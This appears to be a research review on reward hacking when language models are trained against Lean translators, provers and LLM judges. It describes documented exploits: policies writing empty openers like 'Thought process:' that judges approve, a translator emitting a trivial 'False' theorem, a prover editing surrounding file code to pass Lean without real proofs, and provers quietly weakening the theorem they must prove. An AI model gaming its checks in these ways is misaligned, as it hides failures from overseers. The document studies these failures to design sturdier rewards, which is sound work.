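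Precision held steady even though wrong answers became rarer during the run, which implies that the pipeline accepted a growing share of them. If it had kept accepting 17% of wrong answers, precision would have risen to about 92% by the end. For precision to stay at 84.5%, the pipeline must have accepted about 34% of them by then, twice the share at the start. Youden's index J would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.54, which is still high enough for the policy to keep learning.

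Mild exploitation is one possible cause. Training tends to remove the wrong answers that Lean rejects and keep the ones it accepts. Chen and colleagues also store each verdict and reuse it when the same answer recurs, so a wrong answer that passes once will keep passing. Other explanations don't involve exploitation. The wrong answers that remain late in training may belong to harder problems, on which the translator makes more mistakes. A program that compares answers with a key will also mark some correct answers wrong because of how the policy wrote them, and this will happen more often as correct answers become more common.

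The figures also may not show whether precision changed, because the researchers may have calculated the verified share from the correct share, or the reverse. The verified share divided by the correct share should equal recall divided by precision. That ratio is 1.041 at the start, at update 400, and for the overall recall and precision, and separate measurements would rarely agree this closely.

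### Why stable training is weak evidence about prose

Even if precision was steady, JURY-RL tested only a narrow form of exploitation. It checks only the answer, so the policy's prose never reaches the translator. The main remaining risk is that a loose translation of the question makes a wrong answer provable.

The vote also protects the pipeline from rare exploits. An answer reaches the translator only if it is the most common of eight, so a trick that appears once in 10,000 solutions would almost never be checked. In a run that checked every solution separately, the same trick would be rewarded the first time it appeared.

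Chen and colleagues compared the policy's final answers with an answer key but didn't measure whether its arguments were sound, so the written reasoning could have got worse during training without affecting any of these results. High reward wouldn't rule this out. In an experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), the reward for a model's explanations ended at 0.94 while their true faithfulness fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The logic problems in PRoSFI provide direct evidence on reasoning.

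### PRoSFI, in which the policy writes the formal steps

Chen, Zhou and Zhang used PRoSFI ("process reward over structured formal intermediates") to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a synthetic set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives its premises in English and in formal notation. In one, the premises are that Hattie has moral courage, that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and that if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect. The question is whether it is true that she does *not* gain community respect.

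The policy first reasons in English, then writes a list of formal steps. Each step states one new conclusion, the rule behind it, and the premises or earlier steps it depends on (at most four). In the Hattie example, the first step concludes from two premises that she stands up for her principles. The second combines that with the remaining premise to conclude that the statement in the question is false. A program turns each step into a small logic problem, which Lean's automated tactics or another solver tries to prove. The policy earns the full reward only if the answer is correct and every step passes.

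The policy is therefore its own translator, and it stands to gain reward by translating its reasoning charitably. The dataset limits this by supplying the premises and possible conclusions in formal notation, so the policy can choose only the steps between them and can't drop a condition or weaken the question.

The researchers asked another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was valid. "Soundness" is the share of all outputs that have both a correct answer and valid reasoning. They compared PRoSFI with a run that rewarded only format and final answers, and with a run in which the policy had to write complete Lean proofs after its English reasoning. They tested each model on a set of hard puzzles and an extra, even harder set.

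| Reward | Hard: correct | Hard: sound | Extra: correct | Extra: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

The untrained model got 46.0% of the hard puzzles right and reasoned soundly on 9.0%. Training on final answers doubled its accuracy, but about three-quarters of its correct answers still rested on unsound arguments. JURY-RL also rewards only final answers, though it uses different problems, on which its policies may reason better. Training with PRoSFI gave about the same accuracy as training on final answers, and more than three times the rate of sound reasoning on the hard set.

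The method also worked on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than in any training puzzle, soundness was 80.9% with PRoSFI and 47.9% with the answer-only reward.

### The gap between full reward and sound reasoning

Chen, Zhou and Zhang warn that verified steps may not cover all of the reasoning. This applies here because nothing compares the list of steps with the English. The policy could argue in English that Hattie must stand up for her principles *because* she gains respect, which reverses the premise, and then write the two correct formal steps. Every step would pass, and the argument would earn the full reward.

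The researchers don't report how often PRoSFI's outputs earned the full reward, so the exact gap between reward and soundness is unknown. But only outputs with correct answers can earn the full reward, which sets an upper limit on the gap. On the hard set, 93.0% of outputs had a correct answer and 76.1% were sound, so at most 16.9% of outputs earned the full reward with unsound reasoning. On the extra set, the limit is 35.8%. The true figures could be much lower, since many of the unsound outputs with correct answers may have had a step that failed and earned only 0.3.

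The researchers also read ten PRoSFI outputs themselves and thought the judge was slightly too strict. Five contained a real invalid deduction, three were correct, and two had only minor faults, such as the wrong name for a rule. Ten outputs are too few to correct the figures, but they confirm that unsound arguments remained after training.

PRoSFI does not push the policy towards unsound prose, since a bad English argument gets the same reward as a good one when the same good formal steps follow. Soundness probably improved because the policy writes the English first and works out the formal steps from it, so clear reasoning makes valid steps more likely. A separate translator that repairs mistakes would weaken this link, since the policy could get the reward without reasoning correctly anywhere.

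The run with complete Lean proofs is closer to whole-proof checking, and it failed. Only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard set and 4.4% on the extra set earned the full reward. The few proofs that compiled were usually a single call to an automated tactic such as simp, so Lean's acceptance was no evidence about the argument the policy had written. Chen, Zhou and Zhang write that both accuracy and soundness fell compared with the answer-only reward, but in their figures both fell only on the extra set and were somewhat higher on the hard set.

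### The nearest thing to rewarding whole written solutions

*Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work to whole-proof checking in training. Two versions of GPT-4o wrote solutions to new mathematics problems, and GPT-4o translated each whole solution into Lean. If Lean verified both solutions to a problem, both became training examples for a smaller model. If Lean verified one and rejected the other, the smaller model trained on the pair by direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse solutions.

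When the Lean code failed to run, the translator received the error message and tried again, up to five times, which raised the share of code that ran from 60% to 87%. A similar loop led LeanSide's translator to repair students' mistakes. Leang and colleagues guarded against mistranslated questions by translating the Lean back into English and comparing it with the original, but they don't describe a similar check for solutions.

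They read 54 of the verdicts by hand. Lean had verified 32 of 35 correct solutions and 5 of 19 wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of about 26%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. A language model judging the same solutions without Lean accepted more of the wrong ones, 12 of 22. The totals of 19 and 22 wrong solutions should be equal, so one of the counts must be wrong.

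A policy had no opportunity to exploit those errors, because the models in training, such as Llama-3.1-8B, didn't write the solutions and the process ran only once. A wording that fooled the translator could enter the training data, but no later round rewarded the trained model for using it more. Lean's verdicts also brought little benefit. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions Lean had verified and 80.9% after the same on those it had rejected. The full method reached 83.8%, against 82.4% for the model before training.

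Other papers cover part of this setup. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) describes an extension that would translate a policy's reasoning into Lean and reward each step the kernel accepts. Its Lean experiment used fixed rules to translate 187 logic questions, so it tested the translation but not how a policy responds to the reward. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) uses formal-logic checks as a bonus when training a model to reason in ordinary language. Companies may have tried a run with whole written proofs, and may have described it in their models' technical reports or not published it at all.

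### Why whole-proof rewards are hard to build

Time is one obstacle to checking whole proofs during training. In JURY-RL, each training update of the 7B model took about 100 seconds with an answer key. Lean checking added about 200 seconds for 128 answers, one per problem. Whole-proof checking would need a separate check for each of the 1,024 solutions in the update. If each check took the same amount of time, an update would take about 28 minutes instead of five, and probably more because proofs are longer than answers. Storing verdicts wouldn't help much, because a policy rarely writes the same proof twice.

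Long proofs also give a translator more opportunities to fail. The proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected average about 14 steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of failing for purely formal reasons (an invented figure), only about half of the correct proofs would pass. In their data, 35.8% of the failed attempts failed first on the formal side, even though one model had written the English and the Lean together, so it had no one else's English to misread. Harder mathematics is also more difficult to translate. JURY-RL's translator produced well-formed statements for 97% of the problems in miniF2F but only 72% in ProofNet and 67% in AIME 2025, and stating a theorem is much easier than translating its proof.

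Guo and colleagues describe whole-proof translation as a smaller field than statement translation, and its existing tools are also built for another purpose, usually to produce a finished formal proof. *AIProver* (2026) is typical. It instructs the translator to produce a theorem and a complete Lean proof, and to treat the written proof as a guide and "follow its structure where you can". In a reward loop, those instructions would permit charitable translation.

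Researchers also have easier options, such as training the policy to write Lean or rewarding written proofs with a neural verifier. Several projects cited in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* already train the policy to write Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues combine Lean with a neural verifier by using Lean once beforehand to label the steps of written proofs, then training the verifier on the labels. The verifier reads only English, so it needs no translator when it checks a proof. They suggest using it as a reward model but haven't done so, and a policy trained that way could learn to exploit the verifier instead of a translator.

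## Training runs that exploited other learned or incomplete checks

Researchers have seen clear exploitation in training runs with other imperfect checks. In some runs, a model wrote Lean directly and exploited something that the checks around Lean did not cover. In others, a language model graded ordinary text, and the policy found text that the grader wrongly accepted. A translator reward combines both kinds of check.

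### Training a translator with half of a check

In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the translator itself. The model reads a problem in English and writes a Lean statement, which nothing then tries to prove. It earns 1 if Lean accepts the statement as well-formed code and a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges that it matches the English, and 0 otherwise. Training on only 859 problems, with no example translations, raised the share of ProofNet problems on which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed both checks at the first attempt from 4.0% to 26.2%.

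The researchers then removed one check at a time. Without the consistency check, the model learned to give the same simple statement whatever the problem. Asked to translate a theorem about holomorphic functions (differentiable functions of a complex variable), it wrote:

```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

In one run, every output compiled but none matched its problem. In the run without the syntax check, the model copied English sentences from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.7% of these outputs and Lean accepted 0.3%. The judge's prompt had told it to reject formal statements in a "weird format". If these runs used the main run's settings, each collapsed within about 10,000 sampled outputs (859 problems, four outputs each, three passes).

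A translator reward often uses the same two checks, and these results are a good reason to keep both. But the model trained in FormaRL writes the Lean code itself, whereas a policy that writes English affects the code only through the translator. FormaRL also has no prover. If it had one, the statement "False" would get no reward because it has no proof, and the corresponding shortcut would be to write a trivially true statement.

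### What the manual review could detect

With both checks in place, a translator could still write code that compiles and satisfies the judge but misstates the problem. Huang and colleagues checked for this by hand in 100 outputs from a FormaRL translator and 100 from RAutoformalizer, an earlier translator trained on 243,000 examples. They compared their own acceptance rate with that of a model judge, Qwen2.5-7B, counting only code that compiled.

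| Translator | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% | 12.4 points |
| FormaRL | 38.8% | 50.4% | 11.6 points |

The gap was slightly narrower for FormaRL. It should have been wider if reinforcement learning had taught the model to fool the judge, so the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of reward hacking.

The review would have caught a collapse like the ones above, where one check approves nearly everything and a person would approve nothing, but it could easily have missed a moderate drift. With 100 outputs per model, the difference between the two models' gaps is uncertain by at least 9 points in either direction, so FormaRL's true gap could be about 8 points wider than RAutoformalizer's. The judge's figures may also come from a different sample, since no share of 100 or fewer outputs rounds to 50.4%.

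The choice of judge is another limit. The model trained against DeepSeek-V3, so wording that only DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepted would not widen a gap measured with Qwen2.5-7B. Scores from three judges on another FormaRL translator's outputs partly address this. On ProofNet, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 26.7%, GPT-4o 27.5% and Qwen2.5-7B 31.8%. A model that had learned DeepSeek-V3's particular weaknesses should have scored highest with DeepSeek-V3, so this is some evidence against exploitation. However, the measured improvement was smaller with stricter judges. On problems from textbooks outside the training data, the FormaRL model led RAutoformalizer by 2.4 points with Qwen2.5-7B as judge and by 0.3 points with DeepSeek-V3.

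The paper's example of a typical output under both checks shows how a plausible translation can go wrong. The problem supposes that f is holomorphic on an open set and that its imaginary part is constant, and asks for a proof that f is constant. Abbreviated, the two hypotheses in the Lean version are:

```lean
(h₁ : ∀ U : Set ℂ, IsOpen U ∧ …)
(h₂ : ∀ z w : ℂ, f z = f w → Im (f z) = Im (f w))
```

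The first hypothesis should mean that f is differentiable on some open set, but it instead requires every set of complex numbers to be open. This is false, since a single point is not an open set, and a prover could use it to prove the theorem without using anything about f. The second should mean that the imaginary part is constant, but it holds for every function. FormaRL never runs a prover, so its reward is unaffected. With a translator reward that checks only the statement, any written proof of this problem could earn full marks.

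### Provers that changed what they had to prove

In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Meituan's LongCat team (2026) trained a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. The reward required only that Lean accept the file and that the target theorem be unchanged. The model could freely edit the rest of the file because real proofs often need helper lemmas there. Around update 80, the pass rate on training problems jumped. The team found that the model was using the code around the theorem to get Lean to accept files without a genuine proof.

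They wrote a parser that compares the structure of the whole submission with the original statement and rejects such additions, then resumed training from update 80. To measure the effect, they had both versions of the model prove 1,024 training problems.

| Checks passed | Old reward, update 100 | Repaired reward, update 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| … and the theorem is unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
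| … and the new parser finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

About 71% of the proofs that the old reward counted as correct were fake. Training with the repaired reward lowered the apparent pass rate but produced almost three-quarters more genuine proofs (499 against 286). Of the 702 proofs from this training that the old reward would have accepted, 203 were still fake, perhaps because training resumed from a point where the surge had already begun.

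As with a mistranslation, Lean's kernel worked correctly but the accepted file did not establish the intended theorem. Most of the differences made exploitation easier here. The model wrote Lean directly and could call Lean during an attempt, so it could see which code passed and revise it. A policy writing English gets one verdict after it finishes, and can put Lean code into the file only if the translator copies it from the prose.

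Provers can also alter the theorem they are asked to prove. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, trained a prover together with a second model that writes new problems for it. Recent provers learn to correct themselves while reasoning, which sometimes leads them to simplify the statement and prove the simpler version. They counted a theorem as modified if at least one of 16 proofs changed its statement. When the reward had no penalty for this, the share of modified theorems rose from 42.9% to 74.1% over five measurements. The share of proofs that changed the statement could be much lower, since one such proof in 16 is enough for a theorem to count.

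Wang and colleagues then cut the prover's reward from 1 to 0.5 for a proof that changes the statement. They didn't ban changes outright, because they expected a ban to suppress useful self-correction. With the penalty, the modification rate stopped growing and stayed below 40%, but the prover kept most of its original tendency to change statements.

In a translator reward, the prover also receives a statement and has an incentive to change it. The prover in GAR's penalty experiment was the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2, and JURY-RL uses the 32-billion-parameter version. GAR's prover was already changing statements often at the first measurement, so freezing the prover would not prevent this behaviour. Mechanically comparing the proved theorem with the translator's statement would prevent it and, unlike a consistency check, requires no judgement about English.

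### A problem writer rewarded through a fixed translator

GAR's problem writer is in a position much closer to that of a policy rewarded through a translator. It is a language model, Qwen3-8B, that reads two existing problems and combines them into a harder one in English. A fixed translator, Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, turns the new problem into Lean, and the prover attempts it 16 times. If p is the share of proofs that succeed and m the share that modify the statement, the writer's reward is

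(1 − p)(1 − m)

or zero if no proof succeeds. It earns most from problems that the prover can solve, but rarely.

GAR trains a model to write problems in English, and the reward depends on a frozen translator and on Lean. The main difference from the setup in this report's question is that the English contains no argument. The writer could exploit the translator, because GAR tests only whether the translation compiles. A mistranslated problem earns as much as a faithfully translated one if its Lean version is hard and provable.

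Wang and colleagues did not measure whether translations stayed faithful during training, but they did show that the problems became harder for the prover. The untrained prover's success rate on them fell from 29.2% to 7.7% over five rounds, while the trained prover's settled around 20% to 22%. Harder mathematics would explain this, but increasingly odd translations could also contribute. Comparing the English and Lean versions of problems from the first and last rounds would take little work and would separate the two explanations. Even finding that the translations stayed faithful would be weak evidence about long runs, because the writer produced only 1,024 problems per round.

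### Judges that accepted empty answers

The most extreme exploitation happened with judges that read ordinary text. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was correct. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the policy had learned to write only an opening, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept approving. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the outputs became the same opener.

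Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses on five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, single punctuation marks and openers in several languages. For each judge, the table gives the average false-positive rate (the share of these responses it accepted) and the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
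| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (the repaired judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers did not reveal the checks' weaknesses. Qwen2.5-72B correctly judged 94.3% of the responses in VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges, and agreed closely with human graders. LeanSide's translator likewise looked accurate on correct steps but failed far more often on wrong ones.

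Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better on the MATH benchmark, where Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. On general questions, the average fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other.

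The researchers' main fix was to generate 20,000 model answers, keep only the first sentence of each, label these fragments as wrong and add them to a training set of 160,000 graded answers. Judges trained on the combined set, called Master-RMs, rejected almost all the empty responses, and the 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Zhao and colleagues tested the judges only on fixed responses, without training a policy against them. Gupta and Joshi describe a later study that trained policies against a retrained judge and avoided collapse, although a new search still found tokens that the judge often accepted.

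Exploits can also be long and elaborate. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents whose verifier relies partly on a language-model judge. When that verifier served as the reward, agents learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code into their answers until the judge wrongly approved them. An added style check stopped this. Gupta and Joshi also cite a policy trained against a model that scores individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so wording that suited the scorer accounted for much of what the policy had learned. The same test would work on a policy trained through a translator.

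Like these judges, a translator is a neural network that reads text the policy chose. But a judge's approval is itself the reward, while a translator's output still has to compile and be proved. Code strings that confuse a translator would probably produce Lean code that fails. With answer-only or step-level checking, a lone "Thought process:" also contains nothing to verify.

Whole-proof checking is less safe, because the translator also receives the theorem and may prove it unaided when the written proof is empty. A strong translator could often do this for competition problems, since the LongCat team's model proved 97.1% of the miniF2F test problems with at most 72 attempts each. Unless something checks that the formal proof follows the written one, a strong whole-proof pipeline might accept empty proofs as readily as the worst judges in the table accepted empty answers. This is an inference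 that no published training run has tested.

### Which openings training finds

A weakness in a checker has no effect on training if the policy never produces the text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how much this matters. They call a pattern's expected number of rewarded answers per update its exposure:

exposure = answers per update × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

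The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO against seven judges. The study covered 14 patterns of empty or manipulative answer. The untrained policy produced these in only 19 of 174,760 answers, about one in 9,200, and three runs that started from a policy without extra examples showed no exploitation in 300 updates. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with each pattern making up 0.3% to 4% of the examples.

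With the patterns planted, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In all 12 runs, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in these runs. In six other runs, each with only two planted patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, the pattern with the higher exposure took over first every time.

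Exploitation never occurred on easy problems. In a group of eight answers to a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often one of the few successes, so GRPO gave it about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on an easy problem. This confirms the earlier theoretical prediction that the risk of exploitation is highest on problems the policy rarely solves.

In four of the two-pattern runs, the pattern that the policy wrote more often took over first, but in three of those four, the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often, had replaced it by the end of training. A policy might likewise start with a phrase it already uses often, such as "by a standard argument", and later switch to something rarer that the translator mishandles more reliably.

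These results make very rare exploits look less threatening than the earlier arithmetic suggested. A wording that appeared about 50 times in that hypothetical run would earn far fewer rewards than the 234 to 804 that Lyu and colleagues' patterns collected before taking over. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used one small model and a low learning rate. Many rare wordings could also share a feature, such as vagueness, and their combined rewards might reinforce it.

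Common habits are a greater concern. In the invented example from the theory section, 5% of the policy's attempts at a hard problem were vague wrong proofs, and the pipeline accepted 20% of them. With the 256 answers per update that Lyu and colleagues used, the exposure is about 2.6, above the level at which takeovers began in their runs. A policy could produce such proofs without fine-tuning, because it already writes phrases that hide gaps.

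### How a translation followed by a proof differs

The models learned these exploits quickly because they were easy to write and often worked. Writing "False" or "Thought process:" requires no mathematics, and the faulty checker accepted it on a large share of problems. In FormaRL, each check failed completely when used alone, but when both were used the review found no obvious exploit. Adding a prover should make exploits rarer still, but its requirement overlaps with the others. A statement with contradictory hypotheses compiles and is easy to prove, so only the consistency check can reject it.

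The published cases are also the ones that were easy to notice. The LongCat team saw a sudden jump in the pass rate, and Zhao and colleagues saw response lengths collapse. Well-written proofs with a vague step in the right place would cause neither, and the reward could rise gradually, as it would if the policy were learning mathematics.

Nobody has published the exposure of a translator pipeline. Calculating it would require collecting the policy's wrong proofs on hard problems, sorting them by style, and measuring how often each style occurs and how often the whole pipeline accepts proofs in that style. JURY-RL's 84.5% precision can't be used instead, because it is an average over final answers.

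## Freezing the translator and using several translators

Freezing the translator can mean fixing its weights, so that the same network translates the policy's text throughout training. It can also mean fixing the Lean statement of each problem before the policy writes anything. These measures prevent different exploits, but neither prevents all of them, so a designer might also use several translators.

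### Fixing the translator's weights

If the translator trains alongside the policy and also earns reward when Lean accepts its code, both are rewarded when a charitable translation repairs a flawed proof. The text and the Lean code can then diverge, and nothing in this setup corrects this. If the translator's weights are fixed, as they were in JURY-RL, it can't become more charitable than it was at the start.

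Freezing the translator also makes the reward easier to study. As long as the prover and the consistency check stay fixed too, a given text has the same acceptance probability r(y) at update 10 and at update 1,000, so any rise in acceptance comes from a change in what the policy writes. A stronger prover introduced halfway through would fill more gaps, and more vague proofs would pass.

The drawback of freezing the translator is that a model can keep exploiting the same mistake for the whole run. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the judge that approved "Thought process:" did not change during training, so those words kept working.

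### Fixing the statement

If someone writes or checks the Lean statement of each problem in advance, the policy's text can no longer get a false theorem accepted. The prover may still tamper with the file, as GPT-5 did by adding axioms, but a program can detect that by comparing files.

When a problem asks for an answer, its Lean statement needs a blank for the policy's value, and a loose statement will accept wrong values. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* describes a test for loose statements that needs no second translator. The test puts two different answers into the same statement and tries to prove both. If the problem has only one answer and both proofs succeed, the statement is wrong. Among statements from three open-weight translators, Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% and two different answers for 5.4%, so about 12% of the statements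 that could give a reward would have given one for a wrong answer.

Two language-model judges both called 83.1% of these flagged statements unfaithful and both called 7.6% faithful. When told that two answers had passed and asked why, both judges reversed all their "faithful" verdicts. The test caught errors that the judges had missed when they only read the statements. It can't identify a loose statement if the prover fails to exploit it, and it doesn't apply to a theorem with no blank to fill.

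For theorems, people have to check the statements. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* reports that in spring 2026 Meta announced a machine translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations, and that Lean experts quickly found mistakes in it. A laboratory that filled its training set with such statements would have frozen the mistakes along with the correct statements.

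Even with a perfect formal statement, the translator can still fill gaps in the written proof. One possible control is to run the pipeline on an empty proof of every training problem beforehand and discard the problems that pass. On the remaining problems, the written proof would have to contribute something, although a wrong proof with a useful hint might still pass.

### A guarantee on accepted answers

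With the whole pipeline frozen, one can measure its errors in advance and trust only the kinds of verdict that turn out to be reliable. Bourigault and colleagues built a selector, CovCal, that does this with a statistical guarantee. A model with 7 billion parameters writes 32 solutions to each problem, and a program groups them by final answer. The translator tries to formalize the four most common answers, and Lean's automated tactics try to prove the results. CovCal then calculates three numbers:

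- the share of solutions whose answer reached a well-formed Lean statement;
- the share whose answer Lean proved;
- the margin, which is the share behind the leading proved answer minus the share behind the most common unproved one.

It accepts the proved answer only if all three clear their thresholds, and it abstains if Lean proved two different answers.

The margin is the main signal of whether a proved answer is correct. When it was at least 0.5, the proved answer was correct 98% of the time, and when it was negative, 10% of the time. One problem asks for the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the parabola x² = 8y. The correct answer, 16√3, appeared in 88% of the solutions, but the translator could not produce well-formed Lean for it. Another 3% of the solutions answered 16, which the translator turned into "16 = 16", and Lean proved it. The margin was about −0.85, so CovCal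 abstained. Although the translator's prompt forbade such identities, they made up 23% of everything Lean proved.

To obtain the guarantee, one runs the selector on problems with known answers and counts how many answers it accepts (m) and how many of those are wrong (k). A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, converts these counts into an upper limit on the true error rate among accepted answers. With no errors, the limit is

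1 − δ^(1/m)

where δ is the allowed chance that the limit is wrong. Bourigault and colleagues wanted an error rate of at most 15% with δ = 0.05, which takes 19 accepted answers without a mistake. But they also wanted to choose the best of 125 combinations of thresholds on the same data. To allow for that choice they divided δ by 125, which raises the requirement to 49.

The main run had 151 calibration problems, and the selector accepted only about a fifth of them, roughly 30. That was too few to pass the stricter test, and the selector failed it on all 20 random splits of the data. Choosing the thresholds on a separate set of problems avoids the division, and this version passed on 12 of the 20 splits. Using a better translator, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, helped more. It raised the share of problems with a proof from 28% to 79%, and the selector then passed the stricter test on 17 splits, accepting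 about 48% of problems, with 98% of those answers correct.

The guarantee covers only accepted final answers, on problems like the 378 from MATH-500 that supplied the data. On 164 harder competition problems, the selector could not certify anything.

The bound no longer applies once training begins. Its proof assumes that the pipeline is fixed before calibration and that later cases come from the same population. The pipeline includes the model that writes the solutions, which in a reward loop is the policy being trained, so a single update breaks the assumption of a fixed pipeline even if the translator never changes. Bourigault and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in the distribution voids the bound.

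The invented example from the theory section shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the policy always solves half of its problems, and the pipeline accepts 60% of those proofs. The policy never solves the other half, but the pipeline accepts 2.9% of its attempts on them. Then 4.6% of accepted proofs are wrong. After training at β = 0.05, the pipeline accepts 13.8% of the attempts on the unsolved half, and 18.7% of accepted proofs are wrong. A certificate issued before training that at most 15% of accepted proofs are wrong would no longer hold.

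The margin could also stop being useful, because it depends on how the policy's own answers are distributed. If Lean's verdict alone set the reward, the answer 16 could spread from 3% of the solutions to most of them, and the margin would then turn positive. Using CovCal's decision as the reward would keep a rare answer from spreading, as JURY-RL's vote does, but it wouldn't stop a wrong answer that was already common.

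Repeating the calibration during training would restore a guarantee for the policy at each checkpoint. Ten checkpoints that share the 5% allowance would each need 33 accepted answers without a mistake, instead of 19. This is easy when an answer key exists, but for written proofs, experts would have to grade the accepted proofs at every checkpoint.

### What several translators buy

Suppose a written proof goes to k translators and the policy earns a reward only if Lean accepts all k results. Some mistakes will be common to all the translators, because the text itself invites them. Let c be the share of wrong texts with such a shared misreading, which every translator turns into something provable. On the other wrong texts, let each translator err independently with probability e. All k err together with probability eᵏ, so the share of wrong texts that earn a reward is

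c + (1 − c)·eᵏ

The table uses invented values of c = 0.05, e = 0.15, and an 88% chance that a correct text passes each translator. It also assumes that failures are independent.

| Rule | Wrong texts accepted | Correct texts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One translator | 19.3% | 88% |
| Both of two | 7.1% | 77% |
| All of three | 5.3% | 68% |
| All of five | 5.0% | 53% |
| At least two of three | 10.8% | 96% |

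Two translators remove most of the independent errors, and three remove nearly all of them. Adding more can't reduce errors below c, and each added translator causes more correct proofs to be rejected. This loss would probably be smaller than the table suggests, since a proof that one translator can't handle is often hard for the others too. With three translators, the share of correct proofs accepted would lie between 68% and 88%.

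If the errors were random, the majority rule would be the best choice. Its Youden's index J is 0.85, against 0.69 for one translator and 0.63 for three that must agree. The reason to require unanimity is that a policy trained against one translator can learn to exploit that network's quirks, and with a majority of three it needs to fool only two.

### Why training moves towards the shared misreadings

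With one translator, misreadings that the translators share account for 26% of the wrong texts that receive a reward. When three translators must agree, shared misreadings account for 94%, because requiring agreement removes the reward for almost every other mistake.

The tilted-policy formula shows the consequence on a problem the policy can't solve. Texts with the shared misreading earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn eᵏ on average. The calculation treats the rest as alike for simplicity. The table gives the share of the policy's output that the pipeline accepts, all of which is wrong.

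| | One translator | All of three |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.3% | 5.3% |
| Penalty β = 0.5 | 34% | 28% |
| Penalty β = 0.25 | 67% | 74% |

Before training, three translators appear almost four times as safe as one. Under strong optimization they end up slightly worse, because no other kind of wrong text competes with texts that trigger the misreading all three share. The result may be little better on problems the policy sometimes solves, where a correct proof passes all three translators 68% of the time and a text that triggers the shared misreading passes every time.

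These figures assume that the misreading is certain and that the policy already writes such texts 5% of the time. If shared misreadings were much rarer, a run might end before the policy had found them, and removing the independent errors would then be a real gain. The benefit of several translators therefore depends mostly on c, which probably differs between routes:

- Slips such as declaring x a natural number may vary from one translator to the next, so several translators should catch many of them.
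- For a vague proof of a true theorem, c could be close to 1. Every translator can state the theorem faithfully, and the same strong prover then proves all the versions.
- Mistakes that prevent the code from compiling are likely to be shared as well. Any translator that revises until its code compiles has good reason to restore a missing transpose, as the one that Guo and colleagues tested did.

### How often translators and their judges err together

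Nobody appears to have measured c for translators reading wrong proofs. The nearest measurement on translators is from computing infrastructure. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) tested several candidate translations of each of 192 statements, such as rules on which resources need encryption. The candidates disagreed on 152 statements. For 10 of those, every candidate was too weak to guarantee what the English required, a shared error rate of about 7%. There could be more shared errors among the 24 statements on which all the candidates agreed.

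The study also compared ways of choosing among the candidate translations. Choosing from the largest group of equivalent candidates was right in 76.3% of the 152 cases, and in a fifth of the cases no group was largest. Choosing the logically strongest candidate was right in 83% to 91%, depending on how one counts ties. A reward loop could also use the strongest candidate. If one translation implies all the others, proving it proves them all, so the prover needs to run only once. If that translation is too strong, a correct text loses its reward, but a wrong text can't earn reward as long as the translation implies the faithful one.

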